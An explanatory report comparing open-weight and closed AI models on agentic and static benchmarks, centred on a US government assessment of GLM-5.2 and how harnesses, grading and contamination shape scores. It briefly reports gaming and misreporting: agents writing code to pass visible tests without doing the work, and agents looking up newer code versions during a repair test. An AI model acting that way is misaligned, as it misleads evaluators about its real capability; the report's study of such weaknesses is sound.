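# Agentic benchmark scores and the gap between open-weight and closed AI models

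## How agentic benchmarks work and how models are compared on them

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, outside evaluators run their own tests, and buyers and governments use both to judge which models are ahead. Many of the best-known benchmarks for language models are fixed sets of questions that the model answers once each, with the answers checked against a key. Agentic benchmarks instead give the model a job to do with tools over many steps. It might search a database, edit files or write to a customer, and the grader examines what it produced.

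People use both kinds of test to compare closed models, which are available only through the developer's products or programming interface, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Price is a major reason for the comparison. In April 2026 the evaluator Artificial Analysis (2026) rated three Chinese open-weight models as comparable to the leading closed ones at between half and one-sixth of the price. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that open-weight use had surged because flagship models are "too expensive". Whether a cheaper model can replace a more expensive one depends on the task, and the two kinds of test measure quite different things.

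### A static question from prompt to grade

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by domain experts. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the set keeps only questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong, even with unrestricted web access. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

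Researchers avoid reprinting the questions for fear that they will leak into training data, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives this reason for withholding them. The following invented question has the same form but is easier to look up: "An electron is in the lowest energy state of a box with rigid walls. One wall suddenly moves outward, doubling the width of the box. What is the probability of finding the electron in the lowest energy state of the wider box? (A) 0.25 (B) 0.36 (C) 0.50 (D) 1.00." The answer is B.

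The evaluator puts the question and its options into a template that instructs the model to end with the letter of its answer. The model writes one reply. A short program finds the letter by pattern matching and compares it with the answer key, and the benchmark score is the share of correct letters. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes this as a test with few variables, chiefly the template's wording and the settings that control how random the model's output is. When Epoch's researchers varied both for gpt-oss, a downloadable OpenAI model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, each worth about half a percentage point, a spread that size can arise by chance. The researchers found that providers, the companies that run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them, were a larger source of error. Some cut replies short or returned errors,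 and the evaluators counted those as wrong answers.

GPQA Diamond is saturated, meaning that the leading models all score too high for the benchmark to separate them. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because of this saturation (*GPQA Diamond*).

### A customer-service task from prompt to grade

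τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") simulates customer service. Its developer, a company that builds support agents for businesses, launched it in June 2024, and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announced the current version in March 2026.

In one airline case, a language model plays a customer, Mia Li, following instructions that the model under test never sees. She wants to change her most recent reservation to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline cannot change the ticket, she wants to cancel it and book another. The model under test plays the support agent. It has the airline's written policy and tools for looking up customers and for booking, changing and cancelling reservations. The policy forbids changing basic-economy tickets, and it forbids cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking.

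Mia asks for the change. The agent looks up her reservation and finds a basic-economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. the day before. Its instructions give the current time as 3 p.m. The agent isn't allowed to change a basic-economy ticket, but it may still cancel this one because the booking is only 21 hours old. It should explain this, cancel the reservation and book the San Francisco flight. The agent fails if it only refuses the change. It also fails if it makes the change with the update tool, even though that would please Mia.

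The customer's request contains none of the facts that decide the case. The agent has to know which record to fetch, notice the time on it and apply two rules in the right order, and it cannot start again after the cancellation. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the airline's database with the state that a correct run would leave. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

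### The agent loop and the harness

A language model by itself only turns text into text. To look up Mia's reservation it needs a program around it, which researchers call a harness or scaffold. The two work in a loop:

1. The harness assembles the context, the text that the model will read: instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the history so far.
2. The model picks an action, such as a call to the lookup tool or a message to the customer.
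3. The harness carries out the action and records the result.
4. A stopping rule either ends the run or sends the loop back to the beginning.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) formally defines a harness as three procedures, h = (C, U, T), that operate on a state s. The state holds the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. C builds the context from the state, and the model m responds with an action. U executes the action, collects the observation and updates the state. T determines when to stop. An agent is the pair (m, h), and a benchmark score measures that pair. In the paper's tests of five open-weight models on medical tasks, the harness and its fit with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

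Each procedure can determine the outcome of a case like Mia's. If a conversation runs so long that C has to summarise the older part, the summary may leave out the 24-hour rule, and the model then cannot apply it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, warns that safety constraints can be lost this way, because a method that compresses the history to what the task seems to need can drop a rule that has not come up yet. U determines which tools are available and how much an error message reveals.

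Agentic benchmarks can also limit how long an agent works. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets a limit of 50 turns for one test of business software and 500 for a test of long office projects. In the office test, the harness also kills any command that runs longer than 20 minutes, and the graders ignore any file the agent has not submitted through a "finish" tool. Under these rules, a slow agent can fail even with a sound plan because it doesn't finish carrying it out. For static questions, the only real equivalent is a cap on the length of the reply.

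### Grading a final state

Checking the final state suits tasks that an agent can complete in several ways, but the benchmark's designers must decide how much credit to give for partial success. AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis's business-software test, checks both objectives that the agent must achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end. The score for a task is the share of objectives completed, or zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use in real products, requires exact state changes and gives no partial credit. An agent that achieves nine of ten objectives and breaks no guardrails would score 90% under AutomationBench-AA's rule and zero under *E-Bench*'s.

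An agent can also leave the system in the correct final state without producing a useful result. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks in simulated business software. Its grader checks the state of the system and, separately, a form on which the agent reports its answer. Excluding groups of tasks that no model could pass, 77% of the failures on 20-subtask chains had every state check right and only the form wrong. A benchmark that checked only the state would have counted those runs as successes. Nearly all of them came from two of the simulated worlds, so the exact share reflects those worlds more than agents in general.

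Graders can also be wrong. A reviewer who tried to cheat the grader in *APIFlow-Bench* found six ways to do it, and Wan and colleagues then closed them all. Sierra corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous cases in the older parts of τ-bench after outside audits. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem in an earlier revision of τ-bench through a policy loophole that the designers had missed. The benchmark recorded a failure even though the customer got a better result.

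### Errors that compound, and why recovery matters

In an agentic task, one mistake can ruin every step that follows, whereas a wrong answer to one GPQA question doesn't affect the other 197. In the simplest model of this, a task has N steps, the agent gets each one right independently with probability p, and any error makes the whole task fail. The agent's chance of success is then p^N.

An agent with 98% reliability per step completes a 20-step task about 67% of the time (0.98^20), while one with 95% reliability completes it about 36% of the time. A three-point difference on single steps, which a question set might not detect, becomes a 31-point difference on the whole task. If agents really failed this way, a small weakness in open-weight models would produce a wide gap on long tasks.

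Agents can notice and repair errors, however, which raises their success rate. If the agent with 95% reliability catches and fixes four of every five mistakes before they do harm, only 1% of its steps contain a lasting error, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Single-step accuracy alone cannot predict this rate, which also depends on how well the agent reads error messages and checks its own work.

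Wan and colleagues directly tested the assumption that subtasks succeed or fail independently. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks, which under that assumption predicts about 35% on chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Recovery is only one possible reason for the difference. Part of it comes from the grading, since a long chain has to pass only the final check and the earlier checks on which the result depends. Wan and colleagues also point out that success is correlated within a run, so a model that copes with the early part of a simulated world tends to cope with the rest. Success rates were still lower on longer chains. Across 19 models, the average fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on 20-subtask chains, again excluding tasks that no model passed.

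Errors also come in clusters. In software tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 40.4% of steps were wrong when the previous step was wrong, against 3.0% after a correct step. If those rates held throughout a 20-step task, about 54% of runs would have no wrong steps (0.97^20). If errors were independent, the same long-run error rate of about 4.8% of steps would leave only 37% of runs error-free. Clustering therefore produces more error-free runs than the simple formula predicts, but also some runs that go badly wrong. In the same data, 69.5% of runs that contained a mistake did not solve the task.

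Whether an agent corrects a problem depends a lot on whether anything alerts it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival environment, most agents eventually got past explicit errors, often after long trial and error, but they overlooked necessary steps when no error message prompted them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample contains only failures, these figures cannot show how often agents recover overall. They do suggest that many failing agents already had the information they needed.

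*The Horizon Gap* calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right. Independent compounding explains why long tasks can magnify small differences between models, but not how large the differences become, which evaluators have to measure on long tasks.

### Repeated attempts, chance and cost

The same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another. Models choose their words partly at random, and a different choice early in a run can change the actions that follow. In benchmarks with a simulated customer, the customer adds more variation. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test with real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, even though the evaluators had reset the software to the same starting state.

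Averaging over many tasks smooths this out, but not entirely. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The score of the same model in the same harness varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A published lead of two or three points may therefore be noise if each model was run only once. Repeating runs costs money, so evaluators limit how often they do it. Artificial Analysis runs its 657 business-software tasks once per model and its 66 terminal tasks three times.

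Evaluators who repeat a test can report three numbers. The ordinary success rate, or pass@1, is the chance of success on one attempt. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Pass^k, which τ-bench introduced, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. With p = 75% and k = 3, pass@k is 98% and pass^k is 42%.

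Over a whole benchmark, the two measures also reveal something that the average hides. Imagine one agent with an even chance on every task, and another that always completes half the tasks and never completes the others:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Certain on half the tasks, hopeless on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

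A programmer who can run the tests on several candidate fixes and keep the one that works may prefer the erratic agent, but an airline would not, because a mistaken cancellation can't be undone.

The choice of measure also changes the gap between models. On *E-Bench*, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led GPT-5.5 by 87.6% to 83.0% on pass@3 but only by 58.8% to 57.6% on pass^3. Wan and colleagues found the opposite effect among 19 models, with the best and worst seven points apart on pass@5 and 44 points apart on pass^5. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, had the highest pass@5 and only a middling drop in consistency. Almost every model could do almost every task at least once in five tries, but the models differed in how often they succeeded.

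Cost belongs beside the score for the same reason. On the 20-subtask chains, GPT-5.5 cost about 17 cents per attempt at list prices, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost less than one cent. Their success rates were 72.7% and 69.1%, which are too close to distinguish statistically with only eleven simulated worlds. One GPT-5.5 attempt costs as much as about twenty DeepSeek attempts, so DeepSeek is a bargain if the user can reliably identify the successful attempts and undo the damage from the others.

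### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

Most developers of downloadable models release only the weights, the numbers that training produces, and withhold the training data and much of the code. They often still describe these models as "open source". A fully open model also comes with the data and code, so outsiders can study how the developer made it and, with enough computing power, repeat the work.

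| Type | What the developer releases | Main developers and model families, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through products or a programming interface | Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) |
| Open-weight | Trained weights, usually without training data or full training code | Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen), MiniMax, Xiaomi (MiMo), Mistral, Meta (Llama), Thinking Machines (Inkling), Amazon (Ergo) |
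| Fully open | Weights, training data and training code | Ai2 (OLMo), Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus), Hugging Face (SmolLM) |

Definitions of "open" vary. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) classifies models by licence, calling them "fully open" if they have a recognised open-source licence and "open weight" if their use is restricted. By that standard, DeepSeek's models are fully open. The European Open Source AI Index assesses each component separately, including the data, weights, code, documentation and licence. Artificial Analysis (2025) takes a similar approach and rates NVIDIA's Nemotron models as highly open, alongside OLMo.

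The labels apply to individual models, and a single developer may have several kinds. OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss, and Google has released those of its Gemma models. Alibaba offers many Qwen models for download but keeps its "Plus" versions closed. This difference is easy to miss. Postman, the company behind *APIFlow-Bench*, mislabelled one of the Plus versions as open-weight in its launch announcement. Fully open models rarely feature in comparisons at the frontier (the best publicly released performance at a given date), so those comparisons are mostly between closed and open-weight models.

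### Two ways to state the distance

The score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test, in percentage points or index points. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

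An average like that can hide very different results on individual tests. When Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it published scores on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, and on a private set of software tasks from its own businesses. On DeepSWE, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. On Amazon's private tasks, Kimi scored 58.6% and Opus 85.3%. Ergo also went from three points ahead of Opus to 20 behind, so Amazon had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the reversal. One possible explanation is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. Outside developers cannot have trained on tasks that Amazon kept private. Amazon's work may also differ from the problems in DeepSWE in ways that favour Opus, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish between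 the two explanations.

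## The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2: near parity on questions, a wide gap on a private software task

Amazon sells one of the models it compared. The US government has made a similar comparison, and although it doesn't sell a competing model, it does have a political interest in the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing office within the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2026 it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai outside China. GLM-5.2 answered science and mathematics questions about as well as the leading closed models, but it was far behind them on PortBench, a software benchmark that CAISI built and keeps private.

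The Commerce Secretary set up CAISI in June 2025 to replace the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's newer publications use the acronym CAISSI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the office to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. It found that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time of the model's release.

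### How CAISI ran the models

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the faults that Epoch AI found among commercial providers could not affect the scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the evaluators used a compressed version, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. They followed Z.ai's recommended settings and set the model's reasoning to the maximum. To check for errors, they reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Both are question sets, so this check could have missed a fault that appears only in long runs with tools.

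CAISI tested the closed models through the developers' programming interfaces. To measure the most that each model could do, it had the system-level safeguards switched off, which are filters that block dangerous requests. The models could still refuse requests because of their training. Ordinary customers can't buy these unfiltered versions, which matters a lot for cyber tests and probably very little for rewriting a program in another language. Anthropic offered one of the closed models, Mythos Preview, only to selected cyber defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are therefore the fairer comparison for the public frontier.

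For the software tests, CAISI ran all the models in the same harness, the ReAct agent from Inspect. Inspect is an open-source evaluation toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute. ReAct is a simple version of the agent loop in which the model reasons before each action.

Each attempt also had a token budget, which CAISI calculated as follows:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

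Output is the text the model writes. Unique input counts each piece of text once, and total input counts it again every time the harness sends it back to the model. The weights resemble developers' pricing. CAISI (2026) listed prices for GPT-5.4 mini in its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. New input costs 17% as much as output, and input the server has recently processed costs about 2% as much as output.

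The budget was 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 different ones, and the harness resends the growing history so often that total input reaches 25 million. The weighted total is 200,000 + 69,000 + 500,000 = 769,000, which fits within the PortBench budget but not the SWE-bench one. Most of that total comes from rereading, so the rule favours agents that take a few large steps over those that take many small ones.

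### The scores

The table gives CAISI's results in per cent, with standard errors. FrontierScience consists of short-answer science olympiad questions, and OTIS AIME 2025 consists of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
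| FrontierScience (questions) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (questions) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (agentic, public) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| PortBench (agentic, private) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored half a point higher than Opus 4.8 and four points lower than GPT-5.5. The mathematics scores are closer still, but CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, its scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower.

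In PortBench, the model receives a working command-line tool, a program operated by typed commands, and has to rewrite it in a different programming language. CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version and reports the share that it passes. In May 2026 the office planned to publish a detailed description of the benchmark. *RepoMod-Bench*, a public benchmark with a similar design, runs the same tests on the original program and on the rewritten version, or port. The tests check only outward behaviour, so one set can serve for any language. For a tool that counts the words in a file, a test might supply an empty file, a file with unusual spacing and a file that doesn't exist, and check that the port responds as the original does. The tests need to stay hidden because agents that can see them may write code that passes them without reproducing the rest of the program, a problem that *RepoMod-Bench*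 (2026) describes in earlier benchmarks.

GLM-5.2's ports passed 41.7% of the hidden tests, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Its score is no better than that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out earlier in the year, and almost identical to the 41% that CAISI measured for GPT-5.4 mini, a small and inexpensive closed model. GLM-5.2 looks stronger than GPT-5.4 mini on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5.4 mini scored 87%.

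### Item response theory and the size of the gap

A four-point gap near the top of a scale is hard to compare directly with a 36-point gap in the middle. CAISI's method for combining benchmarks offers a way to compare them. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Solving a hard problem shows more ability than solving an easy one, so statisticians estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student together. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

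In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ attempts a task of difficulty δ and succeeds with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are equal to e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI stretches the ability scale so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds:

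lead in points = 400 × log₁₀(ratio of the odds)

Chess ratings use the same scale. A model that leads another by 400 points will succeed 91% of the time on a task where the weaker model succeeds 50% of the time. On a task where the weaker model succeeds 90% of the time, the stronger model will succeed 98.9% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 41 percentage points on the first task and 9 on the second.

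On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5's odds of a right answer are 95.5 to 4.5, or about 21 to 1, and GLM-5.2's are about 10.6 to 1, a ratio of 2 that corresponds to a lead of 120 points. On PortBench, the odds are about 3.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5 and 0.7 to 1 for GLM-5.2, a ratio of 5 and a lead of 280 points. The table below applies the same calculation to the other closed models, rounded to the nearest ten points. It leaves out the mathematics test because a perfect score has infinite odds.

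| Lead over GLM-5.2, in points | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | −10 | 120 | 40 |
| FrontierScience | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 140 | 60 | 180 |
| PortBench | 130 | 280 | 300 |

These numbers are only a rough guide. A PortBench score is the share of hidden tests passed, so a score of 78% does not mean that 78% of the ports work, and the odds are not the odds of completing a task. CAISI's standard errors imply that GPT-5.5 leads on GPQA by 120 points, give or take 75, so the true difference could be close to zero. Its PortBench lead is 280 points, give or take about 40.

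The calculation also treats all the tasks in a benchmark as equally hard, which tends to make leads look smaller than they are. For example, on a benchmark with one easy task and one hard one, the weaker model might succeed 90% and 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. A model with ten times the odds on each task would succeed 98.9% and 52.6% of the time, for an average of 76%. Converting the two averages gives a lead of about 200 points, but the true lead is 400. CAISI avoids this problem by fitting its statistical model to individual tasks. In the May evaluation, it rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, a lead of 460 points. Converting their PortBench averages gives a lead of only about 260.

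A more basic limitation of CAISI's method is that it gives each model a single ability, so GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 should be roughly the same on every benchmark. But the lead is 40 points on FrontierScience and 280 on PortBench, a difference too large to be chance. The overall rating averages leads that differ between benchmarks, so it depends on the mix of tests. In May, CAISI weighted five subject areas equally. If it had given PortBench more weight, the same open-weight models would have come out further behind.

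### Why the gap is wider on PortBench

Saturation partly explains why the GPQA scores are so close. But the odds calculation allows for saturation, and GPT-5.5's lead on GPQA is still less than half its lead on PortBench. FrontierScience is a better check because its scores range from 74% to 83%, which leaves room for a large gap to show. GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 there by only 4.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error, so saturation can't be the main explanation for the close scores.

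Contamination is a more serious possibility. SWE-bench Verified is public and uses real software faults with public fixes, so models may have seen the answers in training. An agent with internet access may also find them during the test. In an earlier review of its own test records, CAISI found agents that had looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. Developers do not have access to PortBench's hidden tests. If GLM-5.2 had learned the public answers and the closed models had not, it would trail them slightly on SWE-bench Verified and by a wide margin on PortBench.

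GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 fits this pattern, growing from 60 points on the public test to 280 on the private one, but Opus 4.8 leads by about the same amount on both. Contamination of GLM-5.2 alone would have narrowed both leads on the public test. Opus may also have benefited from familiarity with the public test. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79% to 87%, while its PortBench score stayed at about 60%. This could reflect familiarity with a popular benchmark, or real progress on small repairs that did not carry over to rewriting whole programs. In either case, closed models' scores can also rise faster on public tests than on private ones.

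PortBench is both private and agentic, so the effects of privacy and tool use are hard to separate. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is more useful here because it included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that test reasoning without requiring a long job with tools. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps these puzzles private, although a few outside companies may have seen them. The following table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5. It includes one public cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, for which CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the tasks.

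| | Public tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and puzzles | GPQA Diamond: 90% against 96% | ARC-AGI-2: 46% against 79% |
| Agentic tasks | SWE-bench Verified: 74% against 81%; CTF-Archive-Diamond: 32% against 71% | PortBench: 44% against 78% |

DeepSeek trails by as much on the held-out puzzles as on PortBench, so an open-weight model can fall far behind even on tasks that don't involve tools. It also fell far behind on the public cyber test, so making a test public does not always narrow the gap. The gaps are small only on the two familiar public benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. A plausible reading is that open-weight models do best on the kinds of problem that developers have practised on most, whether or not the models' training data contained the exact answers. The GLM-5.2 assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, so it has no private question set that could test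 this reading.

Task length could add to the difference. Rewriting a whole program generally takes more work than repairing one fault, and CAISI allowed twice as many tokens for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in cyber tests, rating GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only with the older Opus 4.5 on longer ones. However, PortBench gives partial credit, so errors should compound less than on a pass-or-fail task. An agent that mishandles one option of a command-line tool, for example, fails only the tests for that option.

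CAISI used the same harness and budget for every model. This makes the test consistent, but it may have suited some models better than others, because a developer may have trained its model to work with different tools and instructions. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, harness and token budget. The mathematics prompt also shows that GLM-5.2 can be sensitive to wording, and CAISI describes no comparable adjustment for the software tests. It also did not report how many PortBench attempts ran out of tokens, which would help to show whether the budget lowered GLM-5.2's score. But to explain the entire gap, the setup would have to lower GLM-5.2's score by 19 points more than Opus 4.8's and 36 points more than GPT-5.5's. That seems too much to attribute to the setup without direct evidence from other harnesses.

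### Z.ai's claim and CAISI's rating

At launch, Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, with "capability roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" for a similar number of tokens. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but rated its overall capabilities as level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

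CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.2 doesn't directly contradict Z.ai's statement about coding, because it also covers science, mathematics and cyber tasks, but CAISI's software results do. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named. It also scored about four points below Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so even the public software test that CAISI ran doesn't support Z.ai's position. Z.ai may have obtained better results by using its own harness and different benchmarks.

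Press coverage at the time was closer to Z.ai's view. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described the model's agentic capabilities as rivalling those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. The education company DeepLearning.AI used Artificial Analysis's figures in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* to argue that developers could get similar agentic and coding capabilities for as little as a quarter of the price. Neither description would have led a buyer to expect the PortBench result. A company that wanted to port old programs to a new language would have good reason to try GLM-5.2 on a few of them before relying on it, since the cost of repairing failed ports could cancel out the savings.

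### Earlier and later evaluations

In its first evaluation of Chinese models, published in September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

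In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was also behind on agentic software and cyber tasks, but the software part of that finding is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 led Kimi by 86.9% to 83.8% on GPQA and by 63.0% to 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Measured by odds, these leads are similar, at about 40 and 50 Elo points. The lead was clearly larger on Cybench, a set of security challenges, at 73.5% to 40.0%, or about 250 Elo points. CAISI's December table had no PortBench results, and without them the contrast between questions and software was slight.

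CAISI added PortBench in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, while DeepSeek's results put it close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 was the second Chinese model in three months that CAISI rated well below its developer's estimate.

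CAISI then turned to cyber capabilities. Its next publication in the series, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), contains no general software results. On September 17 CAISI published an assessment of the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes all the gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Z.ai reports a 50% improvement on its in-house coding benchmark. Outsiders can't run that benchmark, so a PortBench score for GLM-5.3 would be a valuable check on how much of the gap Z.ai has closed.

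### Criticism of CAISI's choice of tests

Some people, particularly users of the Chinese models, are suspicious of CAISI's evaluations. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), an article on a technology website, describes a popular discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News titled "NIST's DeepSeek 'evaluation' is a hit piece". Critics there objected to CAISI's choice of held-out benchmarks. Other users reported that V4 Pro matched frontier models on advanced academic problems at a fraction of the cost. Their reports are consistent with CAISI's scores, which also show V4 Pro close to the frontier on science and mathematics questions.

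The way the government presented the first evaluation gives the critics some reason for suspicion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". An office under his leadership has an incentive to find that Chinese models are behind, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check its results.

In the May evaluation, CAISI responded to the charge of picking tests to suit a conclusion by stating that it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and had not chosen them based on results. This is a good safeguard for the overall rating, but it doesn't apply to a chart in the same evaluation that compares the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report with CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags, because CAISI selected that second group by its results. The GLM-5.2 assessment does not repeat the commitment,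 and it uses a different set of tests, without ARC-AGI-2 and with a new cyber benchmark.

CAISI has also published findings that favour the Chinese developers. It found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and it reported GLM-5.2's near parity on questions in the same table as the PortBench scores. The best outside support for the PortBench result comes from Amazon, which tested different models on different private tasks and found an open-weight model 27 points behind Opus.

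## SWE-bench: why one model has several scores for repairing software

GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified when CAISI ran the benchmark, and 82.8% in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a ranking the company updated until September 2026. Differences of this size are common on SWE-bench because the score depends on the harness, the limits on each attempt and, for open-weight models, the company running the model. These differences are often larger than the gap between open-weight and closed models that people use the benchmark to measure.

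### From a GitHub issue to a graded repair

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A user reports a fault by opening an "issue", and a programmer offers a fix in a "pull request", which the project's maintainers can merge into the code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the pull request that fixed it.

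One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue describes a problem with Django's login function, which queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of Django's code from before the fix. It has to find the right file, change it and submit the change, called a patch. The human fix added two lines that make the function stop at once if the username or password is missing.

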